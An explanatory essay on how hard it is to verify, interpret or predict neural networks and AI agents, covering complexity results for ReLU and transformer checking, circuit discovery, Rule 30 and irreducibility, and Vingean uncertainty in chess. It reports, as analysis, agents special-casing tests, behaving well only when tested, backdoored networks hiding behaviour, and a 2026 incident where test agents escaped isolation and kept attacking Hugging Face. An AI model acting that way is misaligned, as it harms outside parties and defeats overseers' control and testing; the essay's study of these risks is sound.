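EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The hardest of these are called EXPSPACE-complete. Mathematicians have proved, not just conjectured, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. The known algorithms can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n) and passes 10^308 at n = 10.

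### A logic puzzle inside a small network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each condition in the puzzle lists three possibilities, at least one of which must hold, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold together. Suppose a host is choosing guests from Ann, Ben and Cora under two conditions:

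1. Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cora comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Ben stays away, or Cora comes.

The network has one input for each person, which is 1 if that person comes and 0 if not. If x is Ann's input, then 1 − x represents Ann staying away. For each condition, the network adds up the three possibilities and computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

where each $q$ is 1 if that possibility holds and 0 otherwise. The ReLU supplies the maximum. The result is 1 if at least one possibility holds, however many others do, and 0 if none does. The network's output is the sum of these results. If the host invites only Ann, both conditions give 1 and the output is 2. If she invites Ann and Ben but not Cora, the second condition gives 0 and the output is 1. So the output can reach 2 if and only if some guest list meets both conditions.

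The same construction works for any number of guests and conditions, and the network's size grows only in proportion to the puzzle's. A polynomial-time method for checking networks would therefore solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in the proof. A network's inputs can be fractions, and setting every guest to 0.5 would satisfy every condition without deciding anything. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude such values, but it doesn't work. For a small constant ε, it requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 passes because both terms are zero. Requiring the sum to equal ε would allow only 0 and 1.

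Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights take only three different values.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either on, passing its sum through, or off, outputting zero. If we knew which were on, the rest of the network would be linear, and linear programming, a standard method, could answer the question in polynomial time. But k ReLUs can have up to 2^k on-off patterns. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, the number of patterns is bounded, so the problem is tractable however large the network is in other respects.

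### What changes with transformers

Some problems are harder because a transformer can read texts of different lengths. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers that accept or reject a text. Such a transformer could, for example, accept exactly the texts that would lead a coding agent to delete a test. The emptiness problem asks whether a transformer rejects every text of every length, and the equivalence problem asks whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. A developer might want to check equivalence after an update meant to leave behaviour unchanged. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for a model called the unique-hard-attention transformer.

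Their proof relies on the fact that small transformers can check very long counts. Consider a text that lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each. A transformer can look back from each number to the one before it and check that it has gone up by one. With N digits instead of four, the transformer needs to be only modestly larger, but the shortest text it accepts contains 2^N numbers. If the text arranges such counts in rows, the transformer can also compare each entry with the one above it, which lets it check the full record of a long computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to construct transformers whose size grows polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 tokens, far too many for anyone to write down.

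The result is less worrying for deployed models because they can't process texts of that length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, show that if the input length has a limit, an algorithm can always determine whether any input produces a chosen output. For the broad class of transformers they consider, this problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if its size is measured by the number of digits needed to write the limit down. NEXPTIME is a class between NP and EXPSPACE. Someone checking a deployed model with a known context window faces the NP-complete version, which can still be infeasible but is much easier than an EXPSPACE-hard problem.

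The attention also differs from that of real language models. At each position, unique hard attention copies information only from the position with the highest score, while softmax attention takes a weighted average over many positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sets unique hard attention aside because it has no direct connection to softmax attention. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, however, unique-hard-attention transformers can recognise everything that softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits per value can, and possibly more. This doesn't prove that checking softmax transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, because a problem that is hard for a wide class of networks may be easier for a narrower class inside it. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the question of how compactly softmax transformers can encode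 such long counts to future work.

Small details of the model also affect how hard the emptiness problem is. If each position attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the latest one, the problem is as hard as in the general case. Breaking ties in favour of the earliest one instead lowers the complexity to NEXPTIME or below.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves an even stronger result for softmax attention. No algorithm can decide emptiness (whether a transformer accepts no text at all) for all softmax transformers, even those with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a transformer can check whether the numbers of different tokens in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could accept a text exactly when x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of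 b's. It would accept "aaabb", because 9 = 8 + 1. An algorithm that decided emptiness for all these transformers could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

This proof requires numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer, although the number of bits can grow very slowly. Real computers use a fixed number of bits for each value. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 different values, which is too few to distinguish every possible count in an arbitrarily long text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, though it can still be NEXPTIME-hard. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) relies on the same restriction to calculate how well training on short texts carries over to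 longer ones. Without fixed precision, some bounds of this kind are uncomputable in the worst case.

### Certifying that a model never leaks a secret

A more practical version of the problem has a maximum prompt length and a concrete property to check. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) ask whether any allowed prompt makes a language model reveal a protected secret. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. A developer can't always avoid this difficulty by asking someone else for a proof, because unless NP and co-NP are equal, some models never leak but have no short proof of this that a polynomial-time checker could verify. Certification can be harder still if the model samples its tokens at random and is allowed a small probability of leaking, because the checker may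 also have to count how many of the random draws lead to a leak.

Whether certification is tractable also depends on the architecture. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for certain models in which the early layers use only a few neighbouring tokens and a single attention operation then combines the whole text. Certification is co-NP-complete for models with two layers that each attend to the whole text, and current language models have many such layers.

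If the list of prompts is short enough, someone can try them all. Feng and Stiller trained secrets into models and ran the models on all 4,096 prompts in their list. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases, on average. The complete check also had a weakness, since running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of 48 fine-tuned cases.

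### Finding the parts responsible for a behaviour

Researchers could avoid checking every input by finding a circuit, a set of neurons that produces a particular behaviour, and using it to make predictions. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) work out how hard it is to find different kinds of circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of transformers. For most kinds, they distinguish a circuit that works for inputs the researcher already has from one that works for every possible input.

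| What the researcher looks for | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: a small set of neurons that gives the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| Ablation: a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: a small set that changes the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
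| Patching: a small set that produces another input's output when given the activations from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit: a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Unknown |
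| Quasi-minimal patching: a patch with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Gnostic neurons: neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and "co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as the co-NP-complete problems. The first row shows why covering every input can make a problem harder. If someone proposes a sufficient circuit for one input, we can check it by running the circuit and the whole network once each. If the circuit is supposed to work for every input, even checking it requires ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs.

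Limiting the network's depth doesn't make the hard queries tractable. Assuming standard conjectures, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to come close to the smallest circuit for several of these queries, including sufficient circuits, ablation and patching. The robustness query becomes manageable if the set of neurons under test is small, because there are then few combinations to remove. Covering every input this way also requires the network to have few input units.

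The quasi-minimal queries are tractable because their requirements are much weaker. To find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons reproduce the output, and the restored one is essential to the circuit. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think some existing methods find circuits of this kind. Their example is an algorithm that removes one component at a time whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour. They think it sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, even though it is unlikely to find minimal ones.

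The query for gnostic neurons would find a component like the earlier one, which was active in every recorded run in which a coding agent special-cased a test. This query is tractable because the researcher only has to compare recorded activations. For new inputs, she needs a result from the table's right-hand column, and nobody has shown that any query in that column is tractable in general.

### Hard cases and trained networks

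These results describe the worst case, which is the main objection to drawing practical conclusions from them. An NP-complete problem has some hard instances, assuming P ≠ NP, but most of the instances people care about may be easy. The proofs use networks designed to encode logic puzzles or enormous counts. They don't show whether networks trained to continue text or write code are as hard to check.

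There is good evidence that verification can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300 on-off patterns, but they still proved several properties. For example, they proved that the network always advises "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. But these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Bergsträßer and colleagues note that verification tools still largely can't handle transformers. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode large counts, and say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions.

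Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which current methods give conflicting results or find circuits that don't behave like the full network on other inputs. This evidence is fairly weak, because a method may fail when the problem is hard, but also when the method is poor or the behaviour has no small circuit to find. The other reason they give for studying the worst case is more persuasive. Researchers don't yet know what sets trained networks apart, so they can't easily state an assumption under which the problem would be easier.

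Cryptography gives a reason not to assume that real networks will always be easy to check. Feng and Stiller mention that some networks can, under cryptographic assumptions, hide a behaviour from any efficient inspection of their weights. This goes further than NP-completeness, which implies only that hard instances exist and doesn't provide a way to produce them. But it concerns networks deliberately designed to conceal something and doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. It should therefore worry someone who downloads weights from a stranger more than a developer who controlled the whole training process.

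If a checker can't determine whether a network has a given property, a developer can train another network, choose an architecture that is easier to check, or settle for a weaker property. Doing so may reduce performance, and nobody knows by how much for a system as capable as current language models.

### From hard problems to claims about alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann uses several of these results to argue that alignment isn't solvable even when someone has specified exactly what it requires. He cites the proofs by Katz and colleagues and by Bergsträßer and colleagues, and Agarwal's result on how much computation verification takes. He also cites Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which claims that verifying a strict safety requirement is co-NP-complete in some settings.

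Yao draws a much stronger conclusion, that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility. The argument assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause catastrophic harm on any input. A developer who can tolerate a low failure rate, or who can limit the harm by restricting the system's permissions, doesn't need such a proof about the network.

Großmann concedes that the results he cites are "general worst-case results". Such results show only that some cases are hard. To apply them to a particular system, he would also need to show that its network, and the property its developer wants to check, are among those cases.

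## Whether complex behaviour can be predicted without running the system

Even though some networks are provably hard to check, a particular system may still be easy to predict. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued since the early 1980s that for many individual processes, including some with very simple rules, finding out what they do after a million steps takes about as much work as running them for a million steps. He calls this computational irreducibility. If it applied to an AI system, predicting what the system will do would take about as much work as running it, even for a developer who knew every weight.

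### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind consists of a row of black and white cells and a rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new cell colour to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

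Rule 90 makes a new cell black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. If we start from a single black cell and write 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. The black cells are in the same places as the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it, because a sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd. So there is a formula for the cell in row t that is x places to the right of the centre:

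$$c(t,x) = \binom{t}{k} \bmod 2, \qquad k = \frac{t+x}{2}$$

The cell is black if this gives 1. (If k isn't a whole number between 0 and t, the cell is white.) We can check this by writing t and k as sums of different powers of two, without calculating the large number in the brackets. The cell is black if every power in k's sum is also in t's. For row 1,000, t's sum is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Forty places to the right of the centre, k is 520, or 512 + 8, so the cell is black. Two places further on, k is 521, or 512 + 8 + 1, and the cell is white because t's sum has no 1. For a cell in row one million, this takes about 20 comparisons, whereas filling in all the rows up to it would take about a trillion cell updates.

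The shortcut also works for other starting rows. After two steps of Rule 90, a cell depends only on the cells two places to its left and right in the original row, because its own original value contributes twice and cancels out. After four steps it depends only on the cells four places away, and the pattern continues for each power of two. We can reach row 1,000 in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 rows.

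Rule 30 is only slightly different. If the upper-left cell is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two cells above it is black. If the upper-left cell is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. When the first row has a single black cell, the column starting at that cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means black, and nobody has found a pattern in it.

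Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule takes on the order of n² steps, so a method that took far fewer than n would be a very large shortcut.

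Wolfram thinks no such method exists, and he has some evidence. The column doesn't start to repeat in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. He has tried many statistical tests of randomness and trained neural networks to predict the column, without success. He also points out that Rule 30 differs from an easy case by only one term. If p, q and r are the three cells above, Rule 30 gives the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the term qr it would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts like Rule 90's. The product prevents the cancellations that make those shortcuts possible.

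None of this proves that Rule 30 has no shortcut. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same for at least a million. Proofs that a calculation needs at least a certain amount of work are also very rare, and he notes that most known ones show little more than that a program needs time to read its input.

Recent work has narrowed the possibilities a little. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines that read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and output the nth cell of a column. A machine with a handful of internal states can do this for the columns next to the centre in Rule 150. For Rule 30's centre column, the first 131,072 cells are enough to prove that such a machine would need at least 8,191 states. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular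 Automata* (2026) describes a representation of the pattern's diagonals that can make looking up a cell quick, but producing the representation may take a lot of computation. The paper doesn't prove a minimum amount of computation for finding a cell in the centre column.

Rule 30 has small shortcuts. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) combines several steps of a rule into one larger rule, which advances the pattern several rows at a time. The table for the larger rule grows exponentially with the number of steps combined, so that number can grow only with the logarithm of n, the total number of steps to simulate. Irreducibility can therefore mean only that no shortcut saves most of the computation.

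### What irreducibility rules out

Wolfram's general reason for expecting irreducibility is his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. A predictor, whether a person or a machine, would then be no more sophisticated than the system itself, and couldn't expect to work out what the system will do with less computation than the system uses.

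The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, irreducibility doesn't follow from it. Two computers may be able to run all the same programs while one uses a much faster method for a particular problem. Wolfram similarly notes that proving Rule 30 can carry out any computation would show only that suitable starting rows exist, not how long it takes to predict the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

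*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) examines what irreducibility could mean and how much unpredictability each meaning would guarantee. Imagine a population of bacteria that starts with one and doubles every generation. One program finds its size after 30 generations by adding one bacterium for each existing one, which takes 1,073,741,823 additions. Another doubles a number 30 times. A third calculates 2^30 by repeated squaring, in about seven multiplications. The doubling program still goes through every generation, but it gets the first program's result in far fewer steps. So even if a process has no formula, it may still be possible to predict it faster than it runs.

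The version of irreducibility that Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks is closest to Wolfram's own writing relies on the halting problem. As with the safety checkers discussed earlier, the halting problem rules out only a single method that works in every case. Other versions define an irreducible process as one that already uses the fastest possible method. He concludes that even these versions guarantee unpredictability only over long times and for perfectly accurate and precise predictions. By that standard, every natural phenomenon would count as unpredictable, including those that scientists predict very well for practical purposes.

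Predicting a system's exact output may be infeasible even when we can estimate how often something happens and prove that some things never do. In the cellular automaton Rule 30, nobody knows how to find the trillionth cell of the centre column without an enormous calculation, but we can be fairly confident that about half of the next million cells will be black. We can also prove in one line that the cell at the left edge of the pattern is never white, however many rows we generate, because the three cells above it are always white, white and black, and the rule turns that combination black.

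Coarse-grained predictions aren't always easier, though. Suppose someone tells an agent to delete a folder if the trillionth cell of an apparently irreducible cellular automaton is black, and to keep it otherwise. Predicting whether the agent will delete the folder is a very coarse prediction, but it requires knowing the exact colour of that cell. Anyone who claims that irreducibility applies to a coarse prediction about an AI system has to show that the result depends on such details. Many small variations in the wording of an agent's reasoning may all lead to the same software patch, or a single one may change the result.

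### Applying it to AI

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, thinks that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI system will "never do anything bad" if the behaviour of the system or its environment is irreducible. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build a system that isn't irreducible, which means giving up some of the power of computation. He adds that nobody can prove that a person in charge won't do something crazy either.

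Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict with little work. One of his examples is a leftmost cell that is always black. Irreducibility therefore allows some guarantees, but they help a developer only if the behaviour they want to rule out falls within a pocket. Wolfram expects that it won't, for any realistic definition of "crazy", but he gives no separate argument for this. Having infinitely many pockets doesn't ensure that one of them covers the feature a developer needs to predict.

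The Russian-language news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a system, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, that looks for patterns in the behaviour of six-state Turing machines, the simple abstract computers behind the busy-beaver problem. For 11 machines with no previously documented analysis, the system found rules that cover many steps at once, and proved them in a form that a computer could check. These rules make large parts of the machines' behaviour predictable without simulating every step, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

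Neural networks can also find some pockets of predictable behaviour. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trains a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then gives it the first part of a pattern to continue. It usually gets the simple regions right. In the complicated regions it is often roughly right but misses the details, and small errors make later predictions worse. This is one network and one automaton, but it shows that a predictor can be useful for some features of a process while failing at others.

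It is also unclear how irreducible language models are. Wolfram argues that a single pass through a network is too "shallow" to be irreducible, because data goes through each layer only once. He suspects that feeding the generated text back in allows arbitrary computation in principle, but in March 2023 he thought that nearly all of ChatGPT's computations were shallow in practice. That is weaker evidence about current agents, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and run programs before they finish. But a long computation can still be reducible. If an agent spends an hour sorting a list, we can predict that the result will be a sorted list without following each step.

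### An argument against relying on interpretability

Some people also argue from irreducibility that interpretability is a poor basis for a safety plan, comparing AI agents to ecosystems. Ecologists struggle to predict how an ecosystem will respond to a new climate, partly because they can't list all the relevant features in advance and partly because species keep creating new conditions for each other. An advanced AI agent in the open world may be similarly hard to predict. If so, the most efficient way to find out exactly what it will do in an environment is to run it there.

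Even if researchers work out which activations go with an intention to deceive, a pattern found in recorded runs may not hold in new situations, as described earlier. Biologists inferred from behaviour, not from reading DNA, that evolution gave animals a drive for sex instead of a direct desire for as many descendants as possible. The use of contraception makes this obvious. On this argument, developers should rely on secure tests in realistic environments and on simple measures, such as limiting what an agent can do, because a detailed understanding of its internals will probably come too slowly.

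The argument from irreducibility is weakest when it moves from exact predictions to useful ones. Hardly anyone hopes to use interpretability to predict an agent's every action. A more realistic hope is to find, for example, a component whose activation tracks whether the system is being tested, and to discover that changing that activation makes the system behave very differently. That would be an important warning, and researchers could find it without predicting the system's next thousand actions. Irreducibility doesn't show that such facts take a lot of computation to find.

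The argument also seems to imply that we can't predict people, since human brains and their surroundings are at least as complicated as any current AI system. Yet we predict people fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge. We can expect a colleague to come to a meeting without simulating the colleague's neurons. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that we learn people's goals by watching them, and that nobody can yet read goals from a brain. This reply is reasonable, but it no longer relies on irreducibility. The remaining difficulty is that we don't know how to identify goals from internal data, and better methods might solve that.

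Networks are also much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every activation, repeat a run with one number changed, and make as many copies as they like. These advantages don't remove irreducibility, but they make it easier to find pockets of reducibility. Failed attempts to simulate a whole brain are therefore weak evidence about the prospects of interpretability. They aimed at much more detailed predictions and may have failed for other reasons as well.

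New environments are a more serious problem, because evidence from tested situations doesn't guarantee a prediction in an untested one. But that doesn't make the prediction unlikely to be right. Almost every science uses simplified models that could fail in new conditions. These models often do fail in ecology, but they usually keep working in chemistry. We can't tell from the definition of irreducibility whether the study of neural networks will be more like ecology or chemistry. A yes-or-no label such as "irreducible" also hides that some features of a system are much easier to predict than others.

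Testing has the same weakness as interpretability here. Even a secure replica can differ from the real environment, and some situations are impossible to stage, such as one in which somebody has broken the world's standard encryption. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will produce more good behaviour. Even inconclusive evidence from its internals could reveal the problem.

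### Behaviour that depends on the surroundings

What remains of the argument doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. An agent's behaviour arises from the agent and its surroundings together, so studying the agent alone can't settle what will happen. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has received and done before step $t$, then the probability of a whole sequence of actions $a$ and observations $o$ is

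$$P(a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_n,o_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here π is the probability of each action, and E is the probability of each observation. The weights and sampling settings determine π but not E. Each observation affects the next action, so an early mistake about the surroundings can make the rest of the prediction irrelevant.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes METR's finding that agents recognised the attack was unintended but continued to take part. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible,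 peers doing it. We should continue".

If the peers made the difference, a prediction based on this agent's weights and its intended, isolated environment could have been wrong even if it described the network perfectly. The quotation doesn't prove that they did, since the reasons a model writes down aren't always the causes of its actions. Researchers with access to the network could test this by rerunning the agent from the same point without the other agents' messages. If it then stopped, they would have learned something about π that also helps predict what it will do in other groups.

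Even a complete understanding of each agent may not make it obvious what a group will do. An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978 can be adapted to show this. Suppose there are 100 agents, and each joins an attack once a certain number of others have joined. For the first agent this number is 0, for the second it is 1, and so on up to 99. The first agent joins, which makes the second join, and eventually all 100 take part. If the second agent's number were 2 instead of 1, the first agent would still join, but nobody would follow. The two groups are almost identical, and a researcher who studied a random sample of agents from each would probably not notice any difference.

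Anyone who knows all 100 numbers can work out the result in moments, so it isn't irreducible. It is difficult to predict because the prediction requires information about the whole group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues more generally that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups of them, and cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents became better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned.

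Developers can handle some of this dependence by making conditional predictions, such as "this agent will join if it sees others doing so", and then controlling the conditions. If they reliably prevent agents from communicating, they don't need to predict how the agents would influence one another.

Some facts about a network would also hold in any surroundings. Suppose that, whatever text an agent has received, it has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of running a certain command at the next step. Then its chance of running the command at any point in 10,000 steps is at most 10,000 times that, or one in 100,000, even if someone has designed its surroundings to provoke it. Establishing such a bound requires covering every possible text, which brings back the problem of checking a network on all its inputs. And bounding the chance of a command doesn't bound the chance of harm, because a command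 that clears temporary files on one computer may delete the only copy of someone's work on another.

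## Predicting a result without predicting the actions

We can try to predict the result of an agent's actions instead of setting a bound on particular commands. If we know a capable agent's goal, we may be able to predict confidently what it will bring about, even if we have no idea what actions it will take.

The idea began when the novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected one attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know what a far more intelligent character would do, an author would have to be that intelligent too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote many of Arbital's articles.

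### Vinge's Principle and Deep Blue

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5 (lecture slides, *Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to other domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

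Some of the moves are still predictable. An amateur can often see that Deep Blue will recapture when an opponent takes its queen. But even a player as strong as Deep Blue might fail to predict its moves, because the two could choose differently between equally good ones. Being unpredictable also doesn't show that a system is intelligent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that an AI system can surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about, even if it is less capable than they are overall.

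Anyone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program with pencil and paper, as a reader of Arbital's article objects, just as anyone with a network's weights can predict its output by running a copy. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The article claims only that the designers of such a program give up predicting its moves "without machine aid". The principle therefore limits what people can predict from their own understanding of chess, not what they can predict by running the program. The reader also doubts that Deep Blue is more intelligent than people if it merely searches faster, but whether it wins by speed or insight makes no difference to someone who has to predict its next move before it plays.

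Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a capable agent's actions while being confident of their result.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky shows that such a belief is testable. Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to distinguish the two players' skill, so in any given position he would guess that either player would make the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. But he expects Kasparov to win, so a draw or a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against his belief.

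We can predict a win more confidently when the gap in skill is larger. Deep Blue would almost certainly have beaten an amateur, but it won only two of its six games against Kasparov in 1997, losing one and drawing three, so predicting that it would win a given game of that match would have been a poor prediction.

### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that an observer can make the same predictions about two players' moves but different predictions about their results. In every position, the observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, she could give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue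 to lose to any decent player.

A toy game makes the difference easy to calculate. The game has ten steps with four options each, and at every step only one option keeps a win possible. The observer can't tell which option that is, so she gives each of the four a probability of 25%, whoever is playing. A random player has to hit the right option ten times in a row, which happens with probability

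$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

An expert who finds the right option 99.9% of the time wins about 99% of games, because 0.999^10 is about 0.99.

These beliefs are consistent, even though the observer gives both players the same probabilities at every step but different chances of winning. Let $w$ be the winning sequence of ten options and $s$ the sequence that the player chooses. For any particular sequence $x$, the observer's probability that $s = x$ is 1 in 1,048,576 for both players. But a player wins only if $s = w$. The expert picks options because they are in $w$, while the random player's choices have nothing to do with $w$. The observer's probabilities for the moves don't include this connection between $s$ and $w$.

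The connection also affects what the observer learns from watching. Suppose the player chooses the third option at the first step. If the player is the expert, her probability that the third option was right rises from 25% to 99.9%, and her probabilities for the other three fall almost to zero. If the player is random, all four stay at 25%.

In chess, the rules determine which moves lead to a win. A logically omniscient observer, who knows every consequence of their beliefs, could work out $w$ from the rules. They would then predict the expert's moves with near certainty, and their expectations of the two players would no longer match. Real observers can't do this, so they are uncertain about something that follows from facts they already have. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of a box containing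 a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. We could know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will come out. A developer who has a network's weights but hasn't run it is in a similar position.

*Vingean Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that an omniscient perspective "eliminates Vingean agency from the picture". Someone with unlimited computing power could calculate what a network would do in any surroundings, so knowing its goal would add nothing to the prediction. Knowing the goal is useful to predictors who can't do the whole calculation.

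Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes an earlier version of RandomBlue, in which a computer plays according to his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. One reader suggested treating this as a case of asymmetric information, in which one person knows something that another doesn't. That explanation works well if we replace the toy game with a lock that has ten dials of four positions each. As far as an observer can tell, the owner and a stranger might each try any combination, but the observer expects only the owner to open the lock. Even a logically omniscient observer could have these beliefs, because the combination doesn't follow from anything she knows. In chess, however, the observer and the players can all see the whole board.

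An observer of a real chess game usually finds some moves more likely than others, so she can learn from a surprising move. Suppose Deep Blue makes a move she gave a 1% chance. Its search probably found an advantage that she missed, so she should raise her already high estimate of how well it will do. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the most likely explanation is that it randomly picked a bad one, and she should expect it to lose sooner.

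Even a fairly good list of probabilities would produce a weak player. If the observer puts 1% of her probability on terrible moves each time, RandomBlue has about a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky should give zero probability to any dreadful move he was certain Kasparov would never make, and the random player would then never make it. That's right, but an observer who can't always tell a brilliant move from a blunder has to leave some probability on both. A third reader imagined a random player that uses Kasparov's own predictions about himself. It would be much stronger, and if Kasparov could play perfectly, it would be as strong as he is. The gap between the two players therefore depends on how well the observer understands the game.

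### From a known goal to a bound on behaviour

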